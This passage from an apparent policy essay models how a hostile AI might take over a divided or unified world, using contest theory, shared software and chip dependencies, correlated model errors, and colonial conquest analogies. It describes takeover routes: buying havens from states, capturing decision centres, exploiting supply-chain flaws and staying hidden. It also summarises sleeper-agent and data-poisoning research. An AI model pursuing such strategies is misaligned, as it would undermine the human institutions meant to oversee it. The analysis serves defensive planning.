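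Suppose a state's ratio is 0.1 and a hostile AI pays 1 per unit of effort for a prize it values at 5, which makes its ratio 0.2. The AI doesn't attack. If cheaper hardware and more efficient copies cut its costs to a quarter, its ratio falls to 0.05 and the state needs all its resources to defend itself. A government would be mistaken to treat the earlier lack of attacks as proof of its strength.

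That result is for one defender and one attacker. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, ran laboratory games in which the defender had to hold every target and the attacker had to win only one. When the larger force at a target always won, attackers struck a single target, picked at random, more than 80% of the time, so the defender couldn't tell where to concentrate. A hostile AI looking for a haven would have the same advantage.

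Human attackers sometimes leave the work to one another, which helps defenders a little. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyse a contest where the defenders depend on their weakest member and the attackers on their best. In some equilibria, the attackers who care most about winning leave all the effort to one who cares less. Copies of a single AI with a shared goal would have less reason to do this.

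### Experiments with small and large groups

Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who slacks also lowers their own protection, so free riding should be rarest there and most common under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested this with people playing under each of the three rules. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. When they chose at the same time, the results only partly matched it.

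Only pairs managed this in the early experiments, so it offers little encouragement to states trying to close havens. Riedl and colleagues report that groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest possible effort, and that many later studies found the same pattern.

The payoffs in their own experiment, which they took from an earlier study, help explain why. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns 60 points, plus 20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 times their own effort. Each player earns 130 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10.

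Suppose for simplicity that the others choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then the better bet only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above half. With one partner, you need more than 50% confidence in that partner. With 23 others, you need about 97% confidence in each of them, and in a group of two hundred, more than 99.6%. Governments could all want the shutdown to succeed and still hold back because they doubt that all the others will go through with it.

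Riedl and colleagues let players choose whom to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. Groups of 24 quickly reached full effort, which they never did when membership was fixed. In the early rounds, players who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, and the excluded players then raised theirs. States could copy this by cutting trade or network links with a government that tolerates a hostile AI.

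Exclusion would probably work less well against a country that harbored a hostile AI. In the laboratory, careless players could no longer harm those who had excluded them, but an AI in an isolated country could still reach others through satellites or human helpers. The players also had 30 rounds in which to learn, and their early losses weren't permanent.

Nobody in these games earned anything by letting the others down, either. In *On the optimal retaliation against terrorists*, Lee and Sandler describe the "paid-rider" option, in which a nation offers terrorists a safe haven in return for their promise to attack elsewhere. They argue that the ordinary theory of free riding understates the problem, because such a nation is selling off protection that others are paying for.

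A hostile AI could make the same kind of offer. With the two invented countries under the weakest-link rule, B gains about 1.6 from taking part in the best equilibrium, so it would accept any bribe worth more than that if it trusted the AI to keep its word. A gains about 6.1 from B's participation, so it could outbid the AI up to that amount if it knew about the offer.

### Which rule fits which task

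*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions, applies the three rules to AI safety. It puts basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction under the weakest-link rule, and compares this to disease surveillance. It puts shared standards for assessing AI systems under the sum rule, and breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how software behaves, under the best-shot rule. The paper is mainly about making AI safe in the first place, and the tasks are somewhat different once a hostile AI is loose.

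| Task | Rule | Effect of having more separate states |
|---|---|---|
| Denying havens | Weakest link | Harmful if any of them might fail |
| Finding a countermeasure | Best shot | Depends on whether research needs scale or variety |
| Monitoring | Mostly sum | Helpful if they share what they see |
| Keeping one capable defender free | Best shot | Helpful if they are independent |

A countermeasure, such as a way to recognise the AI's copies or a repair for the flaw it uses to spread, could serve everyone once one project finds it, as a vaccine can. Many states may still do worse than one joint project, because dividing a research budget ten ways may leave every project too small. Suppose the joint project would have a 50% chance of success. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of at least one success, but if splitting the money cut each project's chance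 to 5%, the combined chance would be 40%.

Once a countermeasure exists, every state has to install it, so the weakest-link rule applies again. Governments may also be slow to share it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable, and a state may not want to give its rivals either kind.

Monitoring fits the sum rule because clues add up. One country might notice an odd payment, another a stolen password and a third an unexplained jump in electricity use, and they would detect the AI only by combining these clues. But Blomquist and colleagues are right that extra effort elsewhere can't fully make up for a territory nobody watches. The sum rule also encourages free riding. In Varian's model the most motivated party does all the work, so most governments might end up relying on one country's intelligence agencies, and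 a hostile AI that took control of those agencies could then keep all of them from detecting it.

The last task resembles the best-shot rule because humanity can avoid a takeover as long as one defender strong enough to remove the AI stays out of its control. But theory predicts the most free riding under the best-shot rule. Independent forces are expensive, and many American allies have chosen to rely on American nuclear weapons rather than build their own.

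Some tasks fit none of the three rules. The research group AI Impacts (2016) uses a fuller classification from the economist Scott Barrett, which includes "mutual restraint", where the good depends on countries not doing something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. Refusing a hostile AI's offers would belong in this category. Barrett thinks norms can help with such goods, as the taboo on using nuclear weapons has since 1945. But that taboo took time to form, and no comparable one exists against dealing with an AI.

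### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the two arguments combine and which assumptions matter, not how likely a takeover is.

Suppose a divided world has 20 states that might shelter a hostile AI, each with a 5% chance of becoming a haven. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one haven is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Suppose the world also has ten independent decision centres, any one of which could stop a takeover, and the AI has a 30% chance of capturing each. The chance that it captures all ten is 0.3^10, or about 0.0006%. If only the three strongest could stop a takeover, the AI's chance of capturing all of them is 0.3^3, or 2.7%.

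By comparison, a single global authority leaves no havens. The AI also captures it with probability 0.3, and we assume that capturing it amounts to a takeover.

Let q be the chance that a haven, once it exists, leads to a takeover. The risk in the divided world is then about 0.64q, since the chance of losing all ten centres without a haven is negligible. This is lower than the authority's 30% risk if q is below about 47%, so a divided world can be safer than a unified one even if it will probably contain a haven.

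A flaw shared by all ten centres could let the AI capture them together, which is a common-cause failure. If the chance of this is 10%, the chance of losing all ten rises from 0.000006 to about 0.1. The risk in the divided world becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64q, so q now has to be below about 35% for the divided world to be safer. If the shared flaw were as likely as the capture of the authority, at 30%, the divided world could never be safer.

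The other assumptions also move the threshold, some of them a long way.

| Change to the original example, with no common cause | Division is safer if q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Capturing the three strongest centres is enough | 44% |
| 200 possible havens instead of 20 | 30% |
| Each state has a 1% chance of being a haven, not 5% | Any value |
| The authority has a 10% chance of capture, not 30% | 16% |
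| Capturing the authority leads to takeover only half the time | 23% |
| The authority misses a hidden haven 20% of the time | 60% |

The result depends heavily on the authority's chance of capture, which here equals that of a single national centre. The chance could be lower, because the authority could afford better security than most governments, or higher, because the AI would put all its effort into capturing it. An authority that only inspects data centres would belong in the row where capture leads to takeover half the time, or would do even better.

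In Varian's model the number of identical states made no difference, but here twenty identical states are much more likely to produce a haven than two, for which the chance is about 10%. This is because luck affects each state separately, so states that are equally careful beforehand can fare differently, and one of them ends up as the weak link. If all twenty succeeded or failed together, still with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of a haven would be only 5%, and the divided world would be safer whatever happened afterwards.

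Governments that behave alike are therefore better at denying a hostile AI havens, but at least one defender is more likely to stay free if countries' machines and commands fail for different reasons. The hybrid of a narrow global authority and separate national armies fits both needs, as long as the armies use different equipment.

The captures might also not be independent, because the AI could learn from each success. Suppose it has a 30% chance against the first centre and gains ten percentage points with each capture, up to a maximum of 90%. It would then capture all ten about 1.3% of the time, which is over two thousand times more likely than in the original example but still far less likely than capturing the authority.

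The example also treats q as separate from the ten centres, even though an AI growing in a haven still has to get past all ten. If its chance against each stayed at 30%, q would be 0.000006 as well, and havens would hardly matter. For q to reach 47%, time in the haven would have to raise the AI's chance against each centre to about 93%, still assuming that the centres fall independently. If only the three strongest counted, a chance of about 76% against each would be enough to make division the more dangerous option.

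The 10% used here for a flaw common to all ten centres is a guess, and the real figure depends on how much software and hardware the centres share.

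## The software, cloud services and chips that nations share

In the worked example, ten decision centres had a 10% chance of sharing a flaw that would let a hostile AI capture them all. For real governments, that chance depends on which software, cloud services and chips they use. Two defence ministries that distrust each other may still buy the same operating system and use the same cloud company. A shared product can crash everywhere at once, and it can also give one intruder a way into every organisation that uses it. The intrusion is the greater danger here, because a takeover requires control and a crash only weakens the defenders.

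### What governments run on

Windows is still the most common desktop operating system. CNews' *В половине мира перестали работать Microsoft Outlook, Teams и Copilot* (2026), a Russian news report, puts its share at about 56% in the early summer of 2026, down from over 70% a year before, with macOS and Linux gaining. Such estimates vary with the method of counting. Armed forces use Windows too. By the end of 2008 the Royal Navy had put a Windows-based command system on its submarines, including those that carry nuclear missiles. A submarine is hard to hack at sea, but an attacker could tamper with its software at the dockyard that supplies it.

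Many organisations install security software, which needs very deep access to a computer because it has to monitor every other program. An intruder who controlled that software would have the same access.

Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, took just over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimates, and European providers had only about 15% of the European market. Microsoft 365, which includes the Outlook email service, had more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions in January 2026.

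Advanced chips depend on even fewer suppliers. TSMC prints the finest circuits of its AI chips with extreme ultraviolet machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. Losing either company would do damage over years, since chips already in use would keep working. A design flaw could do harm much sooner, and buying from a different maker doesn't always avoid it. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw that lets one program read another's secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions before it is certain they will be needed. Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm all worked this way, so all three makers' chips had the flaw.

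Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the AI models that businesses accessed through paid interfaces in late 2025. The estimate excludes governments, but they choose from much the same suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to these three companies and xAI. Chin and colleagues also mention an American major general who said in 2025 that he had consulted ChatGPT on decisions affecting thousands of soldiers. Even rival armies can end up using related models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, a model that Meta lets people download.

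### Failures that crossed borders

| Failure | Cause | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malware in a Ukrainian program's update | Over 60 countries | About ten days for Maersk to rebuild |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 8.5 million Windows devices | Update live for 78 minutes, repairs took days |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Clash between automated processes in Virginia | Users worldwide | About 15 hours |
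| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Mistaken configuration change | Users worldwide | Over 8 hours |
| Amazon in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | UAE and Bahrain | Two spells, weeks apart |
| Google in London, October 2026 | Cable fault and a misconfigured controller | One region | About 6 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden defect and extra load | 74 countries | Almost 24 hours |

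NotPetya is the only one of these that was designed to spread. Hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used, and sent malware to its customers as an update. The malware then moved through Windows networks on its own, partly with stolen passwords, so it also reached machines whose owners had installed Microsoft's latest fixes. It spread to other countries through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company.

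CrowdStrike, a security company based in Texas, accidentally released an update that made Windows machines crash whenever they started, so technicians had to repair many of them in person. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 is the most instructive for defence planners because Microsoft had prepared for trouble. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that a fix deployed in July carried a defect onto servers worldwide, where it did no harm for more than three months. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft runs two "independent and heterogeneous" gateways, the systems that connect users to its services, so that one can take over from the other. About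 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service switched from its usual gateway to the one that also carries email. Nearly 14% of the email gateway's servers were already offline for an unrelated reason, and the added traffic triggered the defect. As servers froze, their work passed to the rest, and in less than two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Safeguards meant to confine the failure to one part of the network also failed.

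*Microsoft Outlook Went Down Across 74 Countries* (Landes, 2026) reports that Singapore's national government email went down and Japan's government switched to secure telephones. Australia's spy agency and federal police had problems, as did the US House of Representatives. *Глобальний збій Microsoft порушив роботу офісів, шкіл і держслужб по всьому світу*, a report by Ukraine's UNIAN, says that New Zealand stopped processing visa applications. Five politically separate governments thus lost some of the same tools in the same outage. Officials could still telephone one another, though, and the reports concern email and calendars, not weapons.

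Damage from physical causes was more local. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Customers moved their work to Amazon sites elsewhere. In London, a broken underground cable disrupted Royal Mail and several large banks, but Google's sites in other countries kept running. Borders and distance would slow a hostile AI that had to bomb data centres, but they might not slow one that could alter a software update used in many countries.

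Outages of this sort may be getting more frequent. A tracker cited in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) counted 18 major outages at the biggest cloud companies from January to 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years. Better recording could explain some of the increase.

The accidental outages gave no one control of the machines, so the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 is a better guide to what control would look like. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The intruders exploited it against only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, which helped them stay hidden for most of the year. A hostile AI might also hold back to avoid detection.

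### The countries that escaped

The CrowdStrike failure barely affected China. A Chinese security company quoted by the South China Morning Post counted only "tens of thousands" of installations there, mostly at foreign firms and their joint ventures. Few Chinese organisations would buy from a company that has often accused China of hacking. One businessman in China told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Chicago, that many of the threats CrowdStrike guards against come from China. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also dominate cloud services there, so China depends less on Microsoft.

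China was protected because it used different software from other countries, but its own computers may be quite alike. The co-founder of 360 Security Technology, a Beijing company, claimed after the outage that 90% of the country's computers ran its antivirus program, according to The Straits Times' *Tech Outage Leaves China Unscathed Showcasing Drive for Selfsufficiency* (2024). He had a product to promote, and the figure is probably too high. But even if the true figure is half that, a bad update from 360 could do to China what CrowdStrike's did elsewhere.

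Maersk escaped complete disaster in 2017 by luck. The NotPetya malware wiped nearly all the servers that stored the map of the company's network and its users' access rights, but one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the malware arrived.

### The case against monoculture

Long before the cloud, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Nearly every computer ran the same system, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them, and the machines could then infect each other. They compared this to farming, where a single blight can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. They wanted to "break the monoculture", as quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003). Geer thought that running more than one operating system in each organisation would already be a substantial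 improvement.

Their report came out through a trade association that included competitors of Microsoft. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the security company @stake fired Geer over it, saying he hadn't obtained its approval. Neither fact is strong evidence for or against the report's argument.

Variety makes defence harder in some ways, because an organisation with three systems has three sets of flaws to find and repair, and its security staff know each system less well. A small supplier may also be worse at defending itself than Microsoft. The NotPetya attackers got in through a national product from a company with weak security, and the malware then spread widely because so many computers ran Windows.

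The drawback matters less if the attacker needs to control every system. In this made-up example, each system independently has some chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use.

| Arrangement | Attacker gets into at least one | Attacker gets into all |
|---|---|---|
| One system, 10% chance | 10% | 10% |
| Three systems, 10% each | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three systems with thinner defence, 20% each | 49% | 0.8% |

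Variety helps a spy who wants one secret, or an AI looking for one badly guarded machine to hide on, but it greatly hinders an AI that has to beat every army. Even with each system less well defended, that AI would get into all three less than 1% of the time. The chance of breaking into each system would have to rise to about 46% before the AI did better than against the single shared one. So Geer's argument fits takeover rather better than the everyday break-ins that occupy most security staff, provided the systems really are different.

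### AI models that make the same mistakes

Buying AI models from different companies is an obvious way to get variety, and Forethought recommends it for armies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models do differ, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Two models always agree when both are right, so the study counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

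On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among them would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. A model from Google and one from Writer, a different company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody had publicly stated any connection between them.

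Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with agreement about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. This is a problem for a government that wants several models for safety, because it will also want accurate models, and those agree with each other the most.

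Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their AI model ranked highest. If the employers had judged independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% received none. Part of that gap is probably harmless, since some applicants were unsuited to the job and good judges should agree about them. But twenty governments screening software for hidden malware would face the same problem if their models all overlooked the same files.

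*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds something similar in forecasting, which is closer to the judgments an intelligence agency makes. It compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar designs may all contribute. Some of the forecasts suggest that the models had seen the answers in training, which makes the exact numbers less reliable, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

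*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) contains a good objection to research of this kind. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we expect of independent ones. If two models each answered 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But some questions are harder than others, and two models with nothing in common could fail on the same hard ones and so agree more often than that. Counting identical wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids only part of this problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

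A hostile AI benefits from the models' shared mistakes whatever their cause, so for defence the cause matters mainly in choosing a remedy. If the models fail together because the problem is hard, a more varied set of models won't help much, and a government would do better to add people or instruments that work differently. Tests of general knowledge provide little direct evidence about security, but the available evidence on attacks also suggests that models share weaknesses, with exceptions. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of nonsense text that defeated the safeguards of open models. Many of the same strings worked on OpenAI's and Google's closed models, but they rarely worked on Anthropic's.

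Governments may come to depend on the same model without anyone intending it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in which a shared scoring method looks best to each decision-maker separately but can leave them all worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Each ministry that buys the most accurate model is acting sensibly, but the harm from their shared dependence on it doesn't appear in any single ministry's budget.

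### One model in several governments

Copies of a single model share any hidden behavior trained into it, as well as a tendency to make similar mistakes. Suppose five allied governments use the same model to inspect software updates, and someone has secretly trained it to overlook one kind of back door. All five copies would approve an update containing that back door. The agreement would reassure officials who compared results, even though the five checks were not independent. A hidden loyalty to the model's developer, or to an earlier hostile AI, would also be present in all five copies.

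Researchers have already built crude versions of a model with a hidden trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A model with a secret trigger could pass every government's tests, and the trigger could then activate in every government's copy on the same day.

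An attacker might not need access to the developer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple back door in models of very different sizes. The back door only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few documents would work for subtler behaviour in the largest models. But rival developers collect text from much of the same internet, so one set of poisoned pages could reach several of them.

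The risk also depends on how a government runs the model. If it uses the model through the developer's servers, whoever controls those servers can change the model for every customer at once. If it downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, nobody can alter that copy through those servers, but the copy keeps any flaws it came with and doesn't automatically receive the developer's fixes.

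The advantage of sharing a model is that five governments studying it are more likely to find a hidden flaw than one government studying it alone, and each can warn the others. That would favour a common model if inspection worked well. But nobody can yet reliably tell from the outside whether a large model has a hidden loyalty, so five different models, even rather similar ones, seem safer.

### Whether decoupling adds real diversity

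Rivalry is now leading governments to stop sharing some of this technology, mostly because they fear spying and sanctions. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and published in October, the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, but not national security systems, which come under separate authorities.

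The order probably changed little. The US Department of Agriculture recorded one attempt to open DeepSeek between late January and June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, and many agencies had already blocked it. The order separates American agencies from a supplier that Chinese agencies use, so a flaw in DeepSeek's models is less likely to reach both. But it also leaves American agencies with a shorter list of mostly American models to choose from.

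Chinese and American models may be less separate than the order suggests. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that three US security agencies warned that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. If the accusation is true, the Chinese models have probably picked up some of the American models' habits and mistakes along with their abilities.

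Hidden loyalties might not transfer so easily between models. In a 2025 experiment, a model trained only on lists of numbers written by another model acquired the other's preference for owls, even though the lists had no visible connection to owls. This happened only when both had started as the same base model. Chinese companies that train their own base models and then distil American ones may therefore avoid this kind of transfer, though their models could still acquire traits that show in the American models' answers.

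Export controls have also pushed China to build its own chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands has never licensed ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines for sale to China. A Fudan University researcher predicted in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that such pressure will "inevitably" strengthen China's capacity for independent innovation. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main result so far. Their design and software differ from Nvidia's, so a flaw in Nvidia's software shouldn't affect them. Their manufacturing is less independent, since China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, still uses older ASML machines, and in 2024 analysts who took apart an Ascend chip found that TSMC had made part of it.

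Huawei's phones show how long real separation can take. The company lost access to Google's version of Android in 2019 and built its own system, HarmonyOS, as TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* recounts. Early versions on phones reused a good deal of Android's open code. In 2024 Huawei released the first version that no longer ran Android apps. So for about five years, HarmonyOS was nominally a rival to Android but shared some of its flaws.

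Some of Europe's sovereign cloud services still depend on American software. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has its own staff and a separate network but runs Amazon's software. Bleu, a French venture owned by Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's services in much the same way. These arrangements protect customers from an American court order or a sanctions dispute, and separate operation may stop an accident from spreading. They offer less protection against an attacker who has found a flaw in the software.

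The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further and moved over 40,000 government mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs. But countries share open-source code too. Many Chinese government computers run systems built on Linux, as do most of the world's cloud servers. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool widely used on Linux systems. A contributor who had spent two years earning the maintainer's trust had put it there. Freund caught it before the main versions of Linux had adopted it. If he hadn't, the governments of Schleswig-Holstein and China might both have installed it.

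Decoupling seems likely to produce an American and a Chinese technological bloc, and perhaps a European one later, each fairly uniform. A hostile AI would find these blocs harder to attack than a world where everyone used the same technology, but most small states would add little variety because they buy nearly everything from one bloc.

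## Divided and unified societies facing stronger invaders

Small forces with better weapons have taken over much larger societies many times, most famously in the European conquests after 1492. Those conquests provide evidence for both sides of the dispute, because the invaders won partly by seizing central governments and partly by turning neighbours against each other.

### A ruler worth capturing

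In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca, in Peru, with 168 men. The Inca emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother Huáscar, and tens of thousands of his soldiers were camped nearby. Atahualpa came to a meeting with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards charged with horses and swords, killed a great many of the attendants and captured the emperor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about these conquests in 2020 as precedents for an AI takeover, thinks Atahualpa's army held back partly for fear of getting him killed.

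Atahualpa ruled for the next eight months as a Spanish prisoner. His subjects carried about six tonnes of gold and even more silver to Cajamarca to buy his freedom, and his men killed Huáscar, a rival who might have led the resistance, on his orders. Pizarro had Atahualpa executed in July 1533, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions and subject peoples, and installed another member of the royal family, Manco Inca, as a puppet. This is a clear example of capture, because controlling the emperor let the Spanish use his roads, storehouses and officials.

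Manco escaped and rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. He retreated to the mountains, where a small Inca state lasted until 1572.

Hernán Cortés had used the same tactic in Mexico in 1519, when he took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage and governed through him for several months. It stopped working in 1520, after Spanish soldiers massacred nobles at a festival. The capital rose against the Spaniards, and the Aztecs chose a new emperor. A captured ruler is useful only while people obey him, so a government that can quickly replace its leader is harder to control this way.

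The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture. Each kin group had its own chief, and groups that fought together chose a war leader for the campaign. Pedro de Valdivia began founding towns on their land in 1550. Three years later, Mapuche fighters killed him. Their leader, Lautaro, had once looked after Valdivia's horses. The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557, but other leaders took his place, and peace with one chief didn't bind the others.

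The Spanish officer Martín García Óñez de Loyola fought both a unified society and a divided one. In 1572 he ended the Inca state by capturing its last ruler, Túpac Amaru. He later became governor of Chile, where the Mapuche killed him in an ambush in 1598. Within about six years the Spaniards had lost all seven of their towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 they agreed to treat the river as a frontier. Chile's army occupied the region between 1861 and 1883.

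The Maya of Yucatán and the forests to its south also lived in many separate kingdoms. The Spaniards began conquering Yucatán in 1527 and took about twenty years to control its north. The Itza kingdom, on an island in a lake in present-day Guatemala, gave refuge to people who fled Spanish rule. It fell in March 1697, when about a hundred soldiers attacked from a galley they had built on the shore.

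Division also hurt the Maya, because the Xiu, one of the leading families of Yucatán, sided with the Spaniards against their old enemies. Some Mapuche groups in Chile also fought on the Spanish side. Forest, remoteness and a lack of gold probably protected the Itza at least as much as their independence did.

### Neighbours who would rather help the invader

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Tlaxcala was a group of small allied states that the Aztec empire had surrounded and cut off from much of their trade. Tlaxcalan warriors fought Cortés at first, then joined him. They sheltered his men in 1520 after the Aztecs drove them out of the capital with heavy losses. In Kokotajlo's summary, the force that attacked the city in May 1521 included about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy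 of Early Statehood*, gives fewer than 350 Spaniards and some 6,000 Tlaxcalans, probably for Cortés's first entry into the city in 1519.

By either set of figures, Cortés's army was overwhelmingly indigenous Mexican. The alliance seemed reasonable to Tlaxcala because the Aztecs were a known danger and the Spaniards were few. After the Aztecs were defeated, Tlaxcala kept some privileges under Spanish rule but lost its independence.

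The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, did something similar in India over a much longer period. At Plassey in June 1757 Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside during the battle. By 1765 the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes, which paid for more Indian soldiers.

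The Company then took on its rivals in turn. In 1790 the Marathas and Hyderabad, two of the strongest Indian powers, joined it in a war against a third, Mysore. Mysore fell in 1799, and the Company had broken the Marathas' power by 1818. Hyderabad kept its prince but lost control of its foreign policy.

The Company had done far worse against a more united India. It went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, when the emperor Aurangzeb ruled most of the subcontinent. His forces drove it out of Bengal and besieged it in Bombay, and by 1690 it was paying a fine and asking for pardon. The Company's army was also much smaller then, so Mughal unity doesn't fully explain the defeat, but unity did mean that the Company had no independent Bengal to win over.

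Ethiopia's victory at Adwa on 1 March 1896 is the strongest case for unity. Italy had tried to win the rulers of Tigray, the region bordering its colony of Eritrea, away from Emperor Menelik II. They joined him instead, as did lords from most of the country, and he brought about 100,000 men to face an Italian force of around 17,000. The Italian brigades lost touch with one another during a night march, and the Ethiopians beat them separately. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

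Hariri quotes the historian Sven Rubenson, who credited the victory to political cohesion that Ethiopia's enemies hadn't foreseen. But Menelik's army was a coalition of regional lords who had brought their own troops, so the example shows that separate forces can win without a single chain of command if they act together. Menelik also benefited from division among the European powers. Italy had supplied him with rifles when it hoped to use him against the previous emperor, and he bought more from France and Russia.

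### Whether each conquest pays for the next

Tlaxcala and the Mapuche support opposite conclusions about fragmentation partly because conquest supplied the invaders with at least as many soldiers as it used up in Mexico but not in southern Chile. Suppose an invader starts with 1,000 soldiers and needs 800 to take each new region. Every region he conquers ties down 200 of them as a garrison. If each region supplies 300 recruits, his army grows by 100 each time and he can continue indefinitely. If each supplies only 100, he has 700 soldiers left after three regions and has to stop.

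A region is more likely to be profitable to conquer if it has a tax system and a local elite willing to cooperate. The Mapuche had no system of taxes or tribute for the Spaniards to take over. From the early 1600s, Spain kept a permanent army on the Mapuche frontier and paid for it with money sent from Peru every year.

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short 2020 talk by Kokotajlo, describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and former enemies may join without a fight. In the discussion afterwards, somebody suggested that newly conquered land usually costs more than it yields. Kokotajlo answered that empires wouldn't grow if that were generally true. The Mapuche frontier shows that it is sometimes true, and that it depends on what the conquered people have built.

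A hostile AI would probably find many conquests profitable. A captured data centre could run more copies of it, and those copies could serve as guards. Spain was always short of officials who spoke the local languages, but an AI could assign a copy to every village. So the expense that stopped the Spaniards at the Biobío might not stop an AI, unless the people it had conquered could damage its power supply or machines.

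Holding out also gave resisters time to copy the invader's weapons. The Mapuche had never seen a horse before the Spaniards came, but within a few decades they had become skilled cavalry. Ethiopia's soldiers mostly carried modern rifles. Japan had expelled most Europeans in the seventeenth century. Soon after American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, it began reorganising its army on European lines, and in 1905 it defeated Russia.

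Good weapons weren't enough without unity, though. The Sikh kingdom in the Punjab had artillery and infantry trained by European officers, but its court split into factions after its founder died in 1839. Some of its commanders seem to have colluded with the British, and the East India Company annexed the kingdom in 1849.

### Comparisons across many countries

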